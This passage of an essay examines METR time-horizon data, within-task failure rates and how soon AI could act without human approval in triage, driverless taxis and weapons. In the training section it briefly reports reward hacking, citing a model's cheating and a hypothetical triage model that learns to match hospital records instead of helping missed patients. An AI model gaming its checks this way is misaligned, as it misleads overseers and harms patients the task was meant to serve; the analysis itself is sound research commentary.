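Even the finding that failure rates decline may be an illusion. METR observes each task at only one length, so it can't tell how a model would have done on the first half alone. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in every hour, and the rest are easy, with a 5% chance. A model would then complete 72.5% of one-hour tasks and about 58% of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate would seem to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to about 20% in the second, although the risk never changes within any task, because the two-hour successes come mostly from the easy tasks.

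Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. However well METR measures the usual curves, they can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. But repeated attempts at the same task provide extra information. In the example, the chance that two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed is (0.5² + 0.95²) ÷ 2, or about 58%, which equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. Under Zhao's assumptions, this equality holds whenever the risk within each task is constant.

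In METR's data, leading models usually succeeded twice as often as that. This could be because the risk of failure grows as a task goes on, as it would if early mistakes led to later ones, or because tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. But when Zhao used only the tasks that people had timed directly, the pattern was not statistically clear for any of the ten leading models in METR's newer data.

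If risk builds up during a task, a hospital can make an agent safer by dividing its work into short pieces and checking each one. If failures are concentrated in certain tasks, dividing the work helps less, and the hospital needs to find those tasks and give them to people. GPT-5's results offer some evidence that failures are concentrated. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

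Counting doublings in task length as equal steps is also questionable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because success rates barely differ between 2 and 30 minutes, requiring slightly more reliability might cut the usable task length from 30 minutes to 2.

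### From software to patients

The ChatGPT Health results make the constant-rate model's prediction for triage hard to believe. Front-desk triage takes a nurse a few minutes, and under that model Opus 4.6 already has a 99% horizon of 10 minutes, so it should get well over 99% of triage decisions right.

Easy questions show the same mismatch. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the formula predicts about one mistake in 6,000 on questions that take a person 10 seconds. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* got 2% to 4% of their questions wrong, more than 100 times the predicted rate. Google chose those questions partly because AI tends to get them wrong, so the true gap is smaller, but the formula would be right only if this selection accounted for the entire difference.

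METR doesn't claim that its software horizons apply to other fields. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If triage horizons were 100 times shorter than software horizons, catching up would take another 6.6 doublings, adding 29 to 47 months to every delay in the first table.

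METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Assessing a patient who describes pain oddly is very different from completing a well-specified programming task. Some life-and-death decisions do have a clear test of success, such as whether an interceptor hits an incoming drone. But a general-purpose model's time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how well an interceptor will perform, because developers build the interceptor for one job.

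### Fast progress and its sceptics

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* adds to the case for rapid improvement made with METR's chart. It reports how often OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks unaided. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%.

Under the constant-rate model, the first of those increases implies that horizons grew by a factor of ln(0.23) ÷ ln(0.46) ≈ 1.9 in seven months, and the second implies almost the same growth. So horizons on OpenAI's own work doubled in a little over seven months, which supports the slower of the two rates used above.

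The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* covered an earlier report in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that the well-known charts are misleading. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 4 hours on METR's chart. His OpenAI figure already adjusts for unclear or impossible tasks that researchers gave the agents. Part of the difference arises because METR times outsiders it hires, and an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than they do.

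If 46% success at about three hours followed the constant-rate model, OpenAI's 80% horizon would be around 50 minutes. Naam's figure is 16 minutes, a third of that. Success on real work therefore seems to fall at shorter task lengths than the model predicts, which makes the 99% horizon shorter than the 50% horizons suggest.

Other evidence points to faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that growth in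 spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

Predicted timelines for general AI have shortened too. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. According to Digg, another founder, Shane Legg, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50% in November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told readers to expect an "intelligence explosion" in 2027.

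These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and none of them, as reported, gives an error rate. A machine with every human ability could still fail one time in fifty, as people do at many things. Even forecasts that use METR's measure usually concern the 50% horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes guessing that this horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, then seeing a model reach about 12 hours within weeks. The error was large, but a hospital can learn little from it about the half of attempts that fail.

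METR's expectation of a similar trend at higher reliability and the delays Ord describes do concern reliability. The Princeton group found that large gains in accuracy brought small gains in reliability, which is a reason to doubt that the two will always improve together.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who reprinted General Shanahan's comment, goes further than Naam. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable because they learn statistical patterns instead of explicit rules and facts, and that making them larger won't fix this. He favours hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The strong version of his argument, that language models can't become more dependable, is hard to square with METR's results. The 50% horizon rose about 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and under the constant-rate model, failures per minute of human work fell by the same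 factor. His weaker claim, that odd failures on easy cases will persist even as models improve on hard ones, fits the evidence much better.

### Which shortfalls training can fix

Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever scores well. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that need more judgement. Models did less well on these tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

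The steps of a life-and-death decision differ in the same way. Recognition is the easiest to train, because a hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, and developers can show a camera system a million labelled pedestrians. The same records improve estimates of danger. Training should also improve the choice of action. GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies when researchers told it how much worse it was to miss one, and a developer could train a model to follow such instructions more exactly.

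Training against an imperfect check can teach a model to satisfy the check without doing the task well, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating illustrates. A triage model rewarded for matching hospital records could learn to predict what the staff would do. It would then score well without helping the patients whom the staff miss.

Getting a model to pass unclear cases to a person is harder, because developers can correct its confidence only for the kinds of patient or street in their data. Fixed rules for handling missing measurements will therefore probably still be needed.

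Training can make software consistently apply a chosen rule for weighing lives, but it can't settle which rule is right. Some people hold that no machine should choose whom to kill, and better performance would not address their objection.

Training can't supply evidence about rare errors either, and fast progress makes that evidence harder to collect. Suppose a triage program misses 1 emergency in 100 today and its miss rate halves every 4.3 months. It would reach 1 in 1,000 in about 14 months. A hospital with 10 emergencies a day would need another 300 days to confirm that rate, and in that time newer versions would halve it twice more. The hospital would then have to choose between the version it has tested and a newer one that is probably better.

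### Which systems may get there first

Narrow systems have an advantage in closing the gap because their developers can limit the conditions, repeat the same task and count the results. How soon a use becomes defensible will probably depend less on the system's ability than on how quickly people notice its mistakes and whether there is a safe alternative to acting.

| Use without human approval | When a mistake usually comes to light | Safe alternative to acting | Main thing still missing |
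|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi on mapped city streets | At once | Slow down and stop | Enough miles to measure deaths, and updates that don't bring back old faults |
| Interceptor against uncrewed drones | Within seconds | Often none | Published tests with decoys and friendly aircraft |
| Triage in an emergency department | Within hours or weeks, if someone follows up | Call a nurse | Follow-up of every patient sent home |
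| Health chatbot used at home | Often never | Advise going to hospital | Knowledge of what users did next |
| Weapon that chooses people | Often never | Hold fire | A human error rate, and any way to count wrongful attacks |

Driverless taxis are the closest to closing the gap because of their record on serious injuries, but only in the places and on the types of road where they have earned that record. They will have to qualify separately for freeways and construction zones. Interceptors may be next or may already be good enough, but the public can't tell because the results are mostly secret.

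In medicine, software will probably take over triage in stages. Sending a patient with a sprained ankle straight to a fast-treatment area is a natural first step, because staff there will see the patient within the hour and can correct a mistake. Sending someone home without any examination should come much later. That decision is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because it can't see the patient and its maker rarely finds out what happened.

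The gap is expected to close last for weapons that select people as targets, even if their software improves as fast as other AI systems, because armies would still have no way to count wrongful attacks.

Systems may well come into use in a different order, because an army at war doesn't have to wait for a regulator's approval. Russia has already sent a drone to pick its own target in a city, while California has barred Waymo from its freeways.
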